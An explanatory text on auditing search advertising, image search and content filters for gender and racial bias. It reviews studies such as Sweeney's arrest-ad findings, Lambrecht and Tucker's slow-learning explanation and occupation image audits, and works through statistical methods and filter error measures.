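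An auditor can guard against this by reporting plain exposure next to exposure relative to relevance. On the page of ten, the change from 0.66 to 0.76 shows how much of the disparity the relevance scores account for. Raj and Ekstrand suggest using parity measures in this way to look for unfairness in the relevance data. *Equity of Attention* recommends equal attention when there is reason to suspect a bias that nobody can confidently correct. The gap between the two ratios doesn't show whether the women's lower scores are justified. To find out, the auditor needs evidence independent of the ranking, such as ratings from assessors who can't see the candidates' names.

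## Finding the cause of a disparity: the case of search advertising

Anyone who wants to remove a disparity needs to know what produces it. Suppose searches for Black people's names bring up more advertisements hinting at an arrest record than searches for white people's names. There are several possible causes:

- Supply of content: companies may have more to advertise about people with some names than about others.
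- Advertisers' choices: a company may write the arrest wording mainly for Black names, or bid more for them.
- Searchers' clicks: people may click on the arrest wording more often when a name sounds Black, which leads the search engine to show it more.
- The ranking model: the engine may judge an advertisement's quality less accurately, or more slowly, for some names.
- Market prices: other companies may pay more to appear next to white names and so push the arrest advertisements off those pages.

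Some of these causes lie with the advertiser and others with the platform. In their work on Facebook, Ali and colleagues (2019) separate ad creation, when advertisers write and target their ads, from ad delivery, when the platform decides who sees them.

### Swap tests and randomized accounts

A swap test can show that a name made a difference, because only the name changes. But a name may suggest a person's age or class as well as race, and some names are much rarer than others. Rarity probably has little effect on an employer reading a résumé, but it can strongly affect a system that learns from every search.

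An auditor can test how a system treats the searcher by creating identical accounts and randomly assigning a trait to each. Suppose the auditor sets four of eight accounts to "female" and four to "male", and the male accounts see more advertisements for well-paid jobs. There are 70 ways to assign four accounts to each gender. If the gender setting had no effect, each assignment was equally likely, so the auditor can recalculate the gap for all 70. If only the real assignment gives a gap that large, the probability of getting it by chance is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This permutation test doesn't assume that the accounts are independent, which they rarely are when their advertisements come out of the same advertisers' budgets.

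Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used this method on Google's advertising network. In May 2014, each automated browser set its gender on Google's settings page, visited 100 employment websites, and then collected the advertisements that Google placed on the Times of India website, not in search results. The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, so they ran 100 batches of ten and reshuffled the gender labels only within each batch.

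The team trained a classifier on 900 of the browsers to guess the gender setting from the advertisements shown, so they did not have to choose in advance which advertisements to compare. On the other 100 browsers, the classifier was right 93% of the time, and almost none of a million random reshufflings did as well. The advertisements that best identified male browsers were for a coaching service promising jobs that paid over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

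Random assignment establishes that the gender setting caused the difference, but not who was responsible. The coaching company may have targeted men, or Google's system may have learned to show them the advertisement more often. Advertising prices could also explain the difference. A 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that men saw more advertisements for science and technology careers because advertising to men cost less.

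### False alarms from repeated tests

Datta and colleagues ran five gender experiments, and only this one gave a statistically significant result. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with 20 tests it is 64%.

They corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until a result is not significant. Their smallest p-value, 0.0000053, becomes 0.0000265 when multiplied by five, still far below 0.05. The next, 0.12, becomes 0.48 when multiplied by four, so the procedure stops there.

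The May result was therefore very unlikely to be due to repeated testing, but it depended on two advertisements from a single company. When the team ran the experiment again in July, those advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to male browsers, and this number was too small for a significant result.

### Controls that hide discrimination

Auditors who can't assign a trait at random often use regression, which estimates the gap between groups while holding other measured factors constant. These factors are called controls. Suppose an auditor examines who saw an advertisement for an executive job:

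chance of seeing it = a + b × woman + c × senior

Here "woman" and "senior" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if not, and b is the gender gap among people of equal seniority. Out of 100 men and 100 women, 60 men and 20 women hold senior posts. The advertisement reaches half of the senior people and a tenth of the others, so 34% of men and 18% of women see it. The estimate of b is −16 percentage points without the control for seniority and zero with it.

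The second result would be misleading if employers had refused to promote equally able women. Seniority would then partly result from discrimination, and controlling for it would remove that discrimination from the estimate. The regression would correctly show that the gap arises through seniority, but not that the gap is fair. Controlling for clicks has the same problem if prejudice affects what people click on, and so does controlling for job history in audits of résumé search. Reporting the gap both with and without such a control is safer.

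### The arrest advertisements

The best-known disparity in search advertising was discovered by accident. A colleague of the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her name to find one of her papers, and an advertisement asked whether she had been arrested, which she had not. She paid the public-records company behind the advertisement, Instant Checkmate, and found that it had no arrest record for anyone with her name. A search for her colleague, a white man, showed an advertisement from the same company that did not mention arrest. After hours of further searches, the colleague concluded that the pattern was racial. Sweeney recalls that she did not believe him and decided to test it properly.

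In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) chose first names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. Many came from a résumé experiment in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. She then used Google searches and a people-finding site to find 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Where she could judge race from a photograph, 88% of those with Black-identifying names appeared Black and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared white. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements, clearing the browser's stored data each time.

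Of the main companies selling public records, only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". Its advertisements broke down as follows:

| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Advertisements on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Those suggesting an arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Advertisements on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Those suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

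Sweeney used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if wording had nothing to do with race. On Reuters.com, 291 of the advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with an expected count of about 260. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and the difference on Google.com less than once in 100. The test assumes that the advertisements were independent, but results for people who shared a first name may have been related, in which case these probabilities are too low. Some names did not fit the pattern. On Reuters.com, the arrest wording appeared in 81% of Instant Checkmate advertisements for "Dustin", a white-identifying name, but in only 25% of those for "Imani", a Black-identifying name.

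The percentages in the table cover only searches that brought up an Instant Checkmate advertisement, so they understate the gap across all searches. Google.com showed 40 arrest advertisements for every 100 Black-identifying names searched and 4 for every 100 white-identifying names.

Part of that larger gap may come from how Sweeney collected the data. She did most searches by hand but used software for 812 names. Fifteen of the white-identifying first names, including Amy, Katelyn and Molly, account for exactly 812 full names, and searches for them returned only three Instant Checkmate advertisements on Google.com. So the software may have searched only white-identifying names, and may have triggered fewer advertisements than a person would. Without those names, the company's advertisements appeared for about 12% of white-identifying names, still far below the 44% for Black-identifying ones.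 The comparison of wording is less affected by this problem because it includes only advertisements that appeared.

Actual arrest records do not explain the pattern. Searches for three women named Jill brought up ads with neutral wording, although Instant Checkmate's database held arrest records for all three names. Sweeney could not tell which other causes were responsible. The company might have supplied the arrest wording mainly for Black-identifying names, though its founders told her that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Searchers might have clicked on that wording more often when it appeared with Black-identifying names, which would have trained Google's system to show it with those names. She also wondered whether Google's practice of storing ads for quick delivery favoured versions it had already loaded.

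Google called the process race-neutral and said advertisers' decisions determined the outcomes, according to the AFP report *Online search ads expose racial bias, study finds* (2013). By March 25, 2013, the ads had disappeared from Reuters.com, but Sweeney still found them on other sites.

### An answer from the advertiser's side

Google gives advertisers information that outsiders can't see, such as how often their advertisements appear and roughly what they would have to bid to reach the first page. For *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) therefore became advertisers themselves. They combined 62 of Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names, dropped three names that belonged to well-known people, and set up a separate campaign for each of the other 865. The campaigns ran for six weeks in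 2019, all with the same advertisement for federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 per click.

At the end, Google still considered 22% of the campaigns for Black names eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names. The advertiser's choices could not explain this gap because they were the same for both groups. Clicks could not explain it either, since the average click rate was 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. The number of competing advertisers made little difference.

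Prices explained part of the gap. The estimated bid needed to reach the first page averaged $12.15 for white names and $11.21 for Black names, so a $10 bid was more likely to fall short for white names. Adding this estimate to the regression reduced the gap in eligibility by more than a third, from 10.3 to 6.5 percentage points, though Lambrecht and Tucker describe the role of price as small.

They attribute the disparity mainly to how quickly Google's system learns. Google gives an advertisement a quality score that depends partly on how likely people are to click on it, and the system has to show the advertisement a number of times before it can estimate this. Few people clicked on the government jobs advertisement, so every score it received was low, which made Google unlikely to keep showing it. People searched for the white names more often, about 13,000 times a month on average compared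 with 4,600 for the Black names. After six weeks, Google had scored 95% of the white-name campaigns but only 74% of the Black-name ones. In the remaining campaigns, Google had not yet shown the advertisement often enough to score it, so a low score could not yet limit how often it appeared.

When the regression controlled for search volume, the gap fell from 10.3 to 4.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among names with about 550 searches a month, it was 3.3 points, also not significant. Race still affected the outcome through search volume, because Black Americans are a minority and are less likely than white Americans to have common first names. If Lambrecht and Tucker had included volume as a routine control, the regression would have hidden the process they were looking for.

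They illustrate the harm with a system that needs 100 observations to reject a bad advertisement. The advertisement would reach a third of a group of 300 people, but only about 3% of a group of 3,000. Their data support this argument less well than they support the gap in eligibility. The average white-name campaign appeared 88 times and the average Black-name campaign 13 times. Relative to monthly searches, that is about 0.7% for white names and 0.3% for Black names, the opposite of what the illustration predicts. This comparison does not refute the argument, because Google's search figures are rough and a few popular names could dominate the averages. But the study measured which advertisements could still appear after six weeks, not the share of searches that had shown them.

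In a second study, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a government website about employment law on searches that paired the word "discrimination" with one of 11 religious groups or the broader term "Christian". After one day, the advertisement had appeared 18 times for "discrimination Jewish" and 20 times for "discrimination Muslim", and Google had stopped both campaigns because of low quality scores. Most of the others had appeared at most twice and were still eligible. The people who searched most often lost access to useful information, so slow learning can also benefit a smaller group. The 12 campaigns received only three clicks in total, so the study is more an illustration than a test, but it suggests that Google can reject an advertisement after about 20 appearances.

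Slow learning could explain Sweeney's finding if the arrest wording attracted fewer clicks than the neutral wording, because Google would then have dropped it sooner for common names, which were more often white. If the arrest wording attracted more clicks, Google would have been slower to favor it for rare names, which would have worked against the pattern she found. Neither study reports the click rates needed to tell which happened, and Lambrecht and Tucker accept that deliberate choices by advertisers may also have contributed. They identified a cause that can produce such a disparity unintentionally, but did not show that it produced this one.

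### Separating skew from qualifications

A platform may have a legitimate reason to show a job advertisement to one group more than another, because US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with qualifications that the job genuinely requires. If more men than women in an audience can drive a lorry, a platform could argue that it showed a lorry-driving job mostly to men because it was looking for qualified drivers. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed advertisements for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to unbalanced audiences even when the advertiser targeted a balanced one, but they did not account for qualifications.

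Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. They aimed both advertisements at the same audience at the same time, so differences in qualifications, time of day or rival bids should have affected both equally. They then compared the share of women among those who saw each one. If the Instacart advertisement reached relatively more women, the platform was probably reproducing the gender split of the existing workforces instead of selecting people by their qualifications.

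LinkedIn reported the county of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their gender. The team therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half. They could then infer each viewer's gender from the county.

Imana and colleagues tested pairs of job advertisements for delivery drivers, sales associates and software engineers. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but no such skew on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn result doesn't rule out a small skew. The team ensured that each advertisement got at least 340 views, and at that number a difference of less than about 7 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

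The method also doesn't show why Facebook's system behaved as it did. For example, women may have been more likely to click on the Instacart advertisement, and the system may have responded to that. Imana and colleagues still count such a skew against the platform, because being more likely to click doesn't make someone more qualified for the job. An auditor could use the same method on a search engine by bidding on the same job queries with both advertisements, although the audience would then be limited to people who chose to type those queries.

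## What audits of image search have found

Most audits of image search compare the people pictured with a benchmark but do not try to find the cause of any gap. Many use occupation names as queries, because official statistics show how many women and men hold each job.

### Pictures of occupations

Later studies built on Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). In late July 2013, the researchers downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for each of 96 American occupations, and three paid online workers labelled every picture. The researchers then dropped the occupations that were hard to count. For example, hairdressers usually appeared with clients, "baker" returned people called Baker, and "dishwasher" returned machines. The remaining 45 occupations had about the same range of gender shares as the 535 in US labour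 statistics.

The pictures under-represented women. According to the paper, an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its pictures, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. But the paper's model estimates 0.77 women for every man, which works out to a slightly lower 43.5%.

The gap was much larger for some jobs. Women were 27% of American chief executives but 11% of those pictured, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO* (2015). They were 56% of authors but 25% of those pictured, according to Pacific Standard's *Image Searches Misrepresent Women in the Workplace*. The gap for chief executives depends heavily on who is counted. Labour statistics include the heads of small firms, but at Fortune 500 companies women held only 5% of the top jobs as late as 2018. The 11% in the pictures is therefore below women's share of chief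 executives in general but above their share at the largest companies.

Kay and colleagues also reported that pictures exaggerate a job's gender split, so a job that is 75% male looks even more male. Their evidence for this was weaker. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data better than one that didn't, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the pattern is real, it adds to the general shortage of women in pictures of mostly male jobs and roughly cancels it in pictures of mostly female jobs.

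*Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Pew Research Center, 2018) used software to label gender in over 10,000 pictures from the top 100 Google results for 105 common jobs, collected between July and September 2018. Men were 60% of the people pictured but 54% of the workers in those jobs, as HR Dive reported. In 57% of the occupations, men made up a larger share of the people pictured than of the workforce, according to Valley News. For example, most bartenders, probation officers and medical scientists were women, but most of those pictured were men. The study also found that women tended to appear lower in the results, so a count that ignores position would understate their disadvantage.

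Pew's results suggest the opposite of exaggeration. One gender dominated 38% of the jobs but only 21% of the searches, so the images were more mixed than the workforces. The parliamentary audits similarly found that image results differed less between chambers than the chambers themselves did.

Part of this conflict may come from how the studies counted people. Software that sometimes mistakes men for women and women for men makes lopsided pages look more balanced. Counting bystanders can have the same effect. For example, counting male patients in pictures of nurses makes nursing look less female than it is. Kay and colleagues removed pictures that showed both genders, while Pew estimated the gender of each person pictured. The two studies also covered different jobs, and Google may have changed its ranking in the five years between them.

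*An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with the American workforce of 2020. For an occupation with 50% women, it found that 42% of the people pictured were women. The 2013 figure was 43.5% or 45%, so the results show no improvement, but the drop is well within the earlier study's margin of error. Google had raised the share of women in its results for "CEO" by 2019, so an average over many occupations can stay flat while the most publicized query improves.

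The 2021 study also found that pictures under-represented people of colour, who made up 16% of those shown for a typical occupation. Relative to the workforce, white people were over-represented even more than men were, according to Gleason and colleagues. They also cite an audit of six search engines with a different racial pattern, in which results for searches about migrants, in English and German, over-represented non-white people but still under-represented women.

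### "Person" and "intelligent person"

No labour statistics exist for a query like "person", so auditors usually compare the results with an even split between men and women. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) searched the British, American, Indian and South African versions of Bing for images of a "person" and of people with each of 68 character traits, requesting up to 1,000 images per search. In a pilot, paid workers labelled the British results for "person". Of the photographs, 55% showed only men or boys and 27% showed only women or girls.

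Adding a trait shifted the balance toward familiar stereotypes. Bing returned women more often for traits that psychologists class as warm, such as "emotional", and men more often for traits related to competence, such as "rational". The pattern was consistent across the four countries, but this adds only limited confirmation because Bing reused many of the same pictures. For most pairs of countries, seven of the top ten pictures were typically identical, and Britain and South Africa shared nearly 80% of all the pictures.

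Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, compared four search engines in March 2021. They ran 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and California, searched for "person" and "intelligent person" in English, and analysed pictures with a single face. The approximate share of women was:

| Search engine | "person" | "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
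| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex (Russia) | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu (China) | 68% | 46% |

These percentages follow from the odds ratios in the paper. According to the paper, Bing's ratio of 0.23 for "person" means four times as many pictures of men as of women. But its chart shows about 30% women for "intelligent person" on Google, where the ratio is 0.19. The chart and the ratio agree only if the ratio is the square of the number of women per man. Bing would then have shown about two men for every woman, and its share of women would have hardly changed since the earlier study, where women appeared in a third of the photographs that showed only one gender.

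Google's results for "person" were balanced, but adding a single adjective made them unbalanced. Ulloa and colleagues concluded that Google had corrected its results only superficially. That is possible, but they did not observe any correction, and the even split could have another cause. Their findings for Yandex and Baidu are a poor guide to what most users of those engines see, because Russian and Chinese users mostly search in their own languages.

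Wording can matter even more for image generators, which people can use instead of image search. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. The prompts asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Software classified 94% of the people in the Google model's pictures as women and 71% of those in the OpenAI model's pictures as men. It classified 96% of all the people as white.

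The OpenAI model produced 99% men for "a human being" but 73% women for "someone". Balestri labelled gender with DeepFace, which has misclassified many generated women as men in other tests, so the true share of men may be lower. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between two phrases that mean almost the same thing. An auditor who tried only one phrase could have reported a strong bias towards men or towards women, depending on the phrase. Audits of image search that rely on one neutral query run the same risk, although the generators' results don't show how image search behaves today.

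### How pictures portray people

A page can show equal numbers of women and men and still portray them differently. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women pictured as construction workers were sexualized caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. To test for a wider pattern, they asked online workers to rate the top eight pictures of women and of men for each occupation on eight adjectives. Raters judged people to be more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate, when their gender matched the majority in the job.

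These ratings could reflect the pictures or the raters' expectations. Someone who expects a builder to be a man may find an ordinary photograph of a woman builder less convincing. The caricatures suggest that at least some of the difference was in the pictures, but we can't tell from the study how much. Otterbacher and colleagues reported a related effect on Bing, where pictures of "competent" women were less likely than those of "competent" men to suggest status or power.

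Ulloa and colleagues measured the share of a person's visible height that the face takes up. In earlier experiments, viewers judged people more intelligent and ambitious when their faces filled more of the picture, and media have tended to show more of women's bodies than of men's. On Google, the face's share was 6 percentage points lower for women than for men in results for "person", and 20 points lower in results for "intelligent person". The second gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind.

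But on Google there was almost no gap when the queries named the gender. "Woman" and "man" differed by 3 points, and "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man" gave nearly the same result. On Yandex, the face was more prominent for women than for men in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth showed no clear difference. The team made 24 comparisons in all, covering both face prominence and the number of women shown. About half put women at a disadvantage, four put men at a disadvantage, and the rest showed no clear difference. Men's faces were more prominent for several common queries, but the results don't support a general claim that search engines make men's faces more prominent.

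Race has received less attention than gender in audits of image search. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) cites a 2016 study of Google and Bing in which pictures of Black women appeared more often for "ugly woman" than for "beautiful woman". Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa themselves audited how search engines depict AI. On February 27, 2020, they searched for "artificial intelligence" on six engines, using automated browsers in Frankfurt. Two people then coded the top 30 results.

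On every engine except Baidu, more than 90% of the pictures gave AI a human feature, such as a face, a hand or a brain. On Western engines, most of these pictures were too abstract to suggest a race, and those that did almost always suggested white. Only Baidu and Yandex included non-white figures, most of them developers or users of AI. Most figures on the Western engines had no recognizable sex, so gender was less skewed there than on Baidu and Yandex, where results were skewed towards male figures.

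The finding about race depends on an unusual coding rule. Makhortykh and colleagues counted robots made of white material as white because scholars have argued that white robots reflect an association between technology and white people. An auditor who thought white plastic was merely a common choice for machines would get a lower figure from the same pages. The audit can show a skew but cannot measure how far it departs from reality, because there is no population of AI systems to compare the pictures with. One plausible explanation for the skew is that image search relies heavily on the text around a picture and on the standing of the website, and so repeats whatever pictures well-known sites choose.

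### What people actually look for

The audits above used queries that researchers had chosen. To find out what ordinary users see, Gleason and colleagues collected image searches from the browsers of 643 Americans between August and December 2020. They kept only queries that bring up people without naming a person or specifying a gender, which excluded "Taylor Swift" and "fall outfits women". This left 1,481 of the 54,070 different queries. More than 30% of the remaining queries were about fashion, which earlier audits had hardly examined.

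In August 2022 the team ran the queries on Google and Bing from Boston. They paid online workers to label the people in the top 15 results for 220 of the queries, and gave more weight to pictures in positions that attract more clicks. Both engines showed slightly more women than men, but the difference could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, women's share was between 19% and 48% for sports and between 46% and 83% for fashion. After a correction for multiple tests, women's share did not differ clearly in any category from their 50.4% share of the US population.

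This finding is consistent with the studies of occupations. Pictures of women in fashion can offset pictures of men in sport, so results can be balanced overall but stereotyped for particular topics. The study used at most 20 queries per category, so it could have missed fairly large gaps. Still, it shows that the shortage of women in pictures of occupations is a poor guide to image search as a whole.

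Skin tone and age were much more skewed. About two-thirds of the people pictured had one of the three lightest tones on the ten-level Monk scale, and the most common tone was the second lightest. It is hard to say how much of this reflects the country's majority-white population without data on how these tones are distributed in it. Age is easier to compare with the population because census data is available. More than 80% of the pictures showed people aged 40 or under, and in 11 of the 15 categories the average age was significantly below the US median of 38.9. These included medicine, tourism and psychology, as well as searches about children, where a low average age is expected.

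The searches also suggest that some users have to do extra work to find people like themselves. Black participants included the word "Black" in roughly a tenth of their queries about people, compared with about 1% for other participants. Participants were more likely to name a group when they refined a search, for example from "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for women" and then to "fall outfits for black women". Most participants (80%) were white, so the study probably understates how often Americans in general need to name a group in their searches.

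The team removed 659 queries likely to return sexual results, to protect the workers who labelled the pictures. They also set aside 306 queries that named a race or gender. The study therefore can't show whether searches like Noble's "black girls" still return sexualized pages, even though it is the closest of these audits to everyday use.

### Election candidates and Holocaust victims

The Swiss audit of October 2023 found a slightly smaller share of women among the people pictured than on the official lists. Looking for the source of this gap, Rohrbach and colleagues found that searches for a woman's name returned about as many men as women, while searches for a man's name returned more men. Image results for a name evidently include many other people, and men appeared in searches for women more often than women appeared in searches for men.

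Women candidates smiled more often, with an average score of 65% compared with 61% for men. The gap in positive expressions was widest in conservative parties, but most cantons had no clear gender difference. Candidates and parties choose many of these photographs themselves, so Google may have only reproduced their choices. The share of women on a party's list was weakly related to their share of the pictures, which also suggests that decisions made offline affect what Google shows.

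The researchers then tested whether the pictures predicted votes. The share of women among the people shown did not predict votes once the model accounted for party, incumbency and other factors. Candidates with more emotional pictures, whether positive or negative, received more votes, and this was true of both women and men. The link may not be causal, because a well-run campaign could produce both expressive photographs and more votes.

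Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search*, searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 countries, mostly European, in the local languages. Software labelled the people in the 4,381 pictures. Museums and memorials have often emphasized women and children, and the team expected to find more of them than men. Only 40% of the people were women or girls, and 14% were minors. About 20% of the women and girls were minors, compared with 10% of the men and boys.

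About three-quarters of the results showed people in the setting of the atrocity, for example in a camp or during deportation. This was also unexpected, because memorials have increasingly shown victims' lives before and after the Holocaust. The share varied between countries, from close to 100% for Italian searches in Italy to below 50% for searches in Serbian and Hebrew. Ulloa and colleagues had found no effect of location, but they sent identical English queries from Britain and the United States. Changing the language probably matters more than changing the location alone, because the engine then has a different set of pages to draw from.

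The 40% is less certain than the number of pictures suggests. The team did not check whether the people shown were victims, so politicians at commemorations and even perpetrators may have been counted. They relied on earlier tests of the gender-classification software, which can't show how well it works on old photographs of starving prisoners with shaved heads. If the software misclassified many women as men, women's true share would be higher. The study also doesn't compare the share of women in the pictures with their share among the victims, the natural benchmark for a historical subject.

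Women were also slightly more likely to be smiling in these pictures, as in the Swiss audit. Both studies used the same Amazon software to read expressions, so if it wrongly detects smiles more often on women's faces, they would share the error. The two studies differ on whether the society where a search is made affects the results. Makhortykh and colleagues found no relationship between a country's level of gender equality and the share of women in its pictures. They had expected one, partly because a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio had linked the two for other searches. Pictures of the Holocaust come from a fixed historical record, so present-day equality may have less influence on them than on pictures of living people.

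### Pictures compared with text

In a 2024 study of Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, Guilbeault and colleagues found stronger gender bias in images than in the accompanying text, according to Balestri's summary. In *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes*, a Stanford business school article about the study, Reese (2024) notes that images are less likely to show women in science and technology jobs.

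Some of the difference between text and images may come from the medium. A text about what plumbers do can avoid mentioning gender, but a photograph of a plumber almost always shows a person whom viewers will see as a woman or a man. If so, a search engine that moved from text to pictures would make gender more noticeable even if it chose its sources in the same way.

### Effects on viewers

Kay and colleagues ran two experiments on how people respond to such pages. In the first, participants saw eight pictures for an occupation and chose one for an imaginary business presentation. The researchers varied the number of women by reordering real Google results. People tended to choose a picture that matched the majority gender in the job, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive each person looked. They estimated that a picture of a man had about twice the odds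 of being chosen in a job that was 90% male as in one that was 10% male. Participants also rated pages higher when they fitted the stereotype, and women and men made similar choices.

If searchers also click more on such pictures, the click loop could keep them near the top. The preference may also lower a company's satisfaction scores at first if it corrects its results, although nothing in the study shows that people would object for long.

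The second experiment tested beliefs about the share of women in various occupations. Participants' initial estimates were quite accurate. Two weeks later, they saw a manipulated page for the same occupation and immediately estimated again. On average, the page accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, and the person's original view had much more influence. If 7% is the weight that people gave to the page, seeing 50% women instead of 10% would raise an estimate by about 3 percentage points. Later studies often cite the result as a 7% shift in beliefs, which can make it sound larger than it was.

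The parliamentary experiments found a much larger effect, 11 or 12 points for the same change in the pictures. People probably know less about who sits in parliament than about who works as a nurse or a builder, so a page of pictures influences their guess more. Both sets of experiments measured beliefs immediately after people saw the pictures. The two-week wait in Kay and colleagues' study came before people saw the page, so it doesn't show that the effect lasted.

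Other experiments suggest that pictures affect more than estimates. According to Gleason and colleagues, *An Image of Society* replicated the shift in beliefs and also found that the gender and race of the people shown affected participants' interest in an occupation, how inclusive it seemed, and whether they expected to feel valued in it. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's study, changing the gender balance of the pictures affected whom people chose in a hypothetical hiring task. Rohrbach and colleagues cite the study by Guilbeault and colleagues as evidence that pictures with too few women can strengthen viewers' gender bias. These outcomes are closer to real harm than wrong estimates are, but choosing between invented applicants is still very different from hiring someone.

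Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) found that people with sexist views were less likely to recognize gender bias in image search results. A search company that relied on user complaints to find skewed results would therefore receive fewer complaints from these people.

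## Auditing content filters, query suggestions and text results

Audits of image search count the pictures that appear, but classifiers remove others before the engine ranks anything. One filter screens pages and pictures for sexual material, and another system controls which suggestions the search box may offer. Auditors need different measures for what these systems block than for rankings.

### Measuring a filter's mistakes

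Suppose a filter checks 1,000 pictures of each of two groups. Of these, 100 pictures of group A and 20 of group B are explicit. In both groups, the filter blocks 90% of the explicit pictures and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. An auditor can describe its behaviour with four measures:

- the selection rate, which is the share of all pictures that the filter blocks
- the false positive rate, the share of acceptable pictures that it blocks
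- the false negative rate, the share of explicit pictures that it lets through
- precision, the share of blocked pictures that really are explicit

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures blocked | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Acceptable pictures blocked | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Selection rate | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

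The error rates are equal, yet about 33% of group A's blocked pictures are innocent, compared with about 73% of group B's. The gap comes from the base rate, the share of each group's pictures that are explicit. Group B has fewer explicit pictures to catch and more acceptable ones to block by mistake. In general,

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate]

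The last factor is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, for both groups. Group A has one explicit picture for every nine acceptable ones, so the filter blocks 18/9, or two, explicit pictures for each acceptable one it blocks. Group B has one explicit picture for every 49 acceptable ones, so the ratio is 18/49, or about 0.37. If base rates differ, a filter can't have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups unless it never blocks an acceptable picture or never catches an explicit one.

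An engineer could equalize precision by cutting the number of group B's pictures wrongly blocked from 49 to nine, if the filter could still catch the same 18 explicit ones. Raising the number wrongly blocked in group A from 45 to 245 would also equalize precision, but it would help nobody.

Someone with an acceptable picture faces the same 5% risk of being blocked in either group, so equal false positive rates seem the better standard for people who want their pictures to appear. Precision matters more if a platform treats a block as evidence of misconduct and penalizes the account, because most penalties against group B would be undeserved. Selection rates are the easiest to measure, but even a perfect filter would produce different rates for the two groups, 10% and 2%.

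Every measure except the selection rate also depends on who decides which test pictures are explicit. If these people call women's pictures explicit more readily than men's, a filter that copies their judgement will look equally accurate for both.

### Adult-content filters

The Berkman Klein Center's *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*, an early audit of Google's adult-content filter, found that the filter blocked at least tens of thousands of pages that did not meet Google's criteria for blocking. The true number was probably in the hundreds of thousands or more. The audit showed that the filter made many mistakes, but calculating its false positive rate would also require the number of acceptable pages it let through.

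In *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, Google still warns site owners that SafeSearch may wrongly filter some sites, including lingerie, massage and sex education sites, and explains how to check. Owners who don't check may never learn why they lost visitors.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that three widely used "not safe for work" image classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday things. The classifiers also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people, so the errors did not always fall on the groups that other audits find at a disadvantage. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on paintings and other artistic nudes, and two of them had significantly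 higher false positive rates for images of women.

Some classifiers also score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through commercial tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google's tool gave its highest raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination, and Microsoft's classified the picture as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. Microsoft's tool also gave a raciness score of 96% to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14% to a photograph of two men in underwear.

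One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested Microsoft's tool on himself. He scored below 22% bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when he held the bra beside him. The person was the same each time, so the tool was evidently reacting to the bra. A rule that treats bras as racy doesn't mention gender but affects mostly women, so it may be indirect discrimination.

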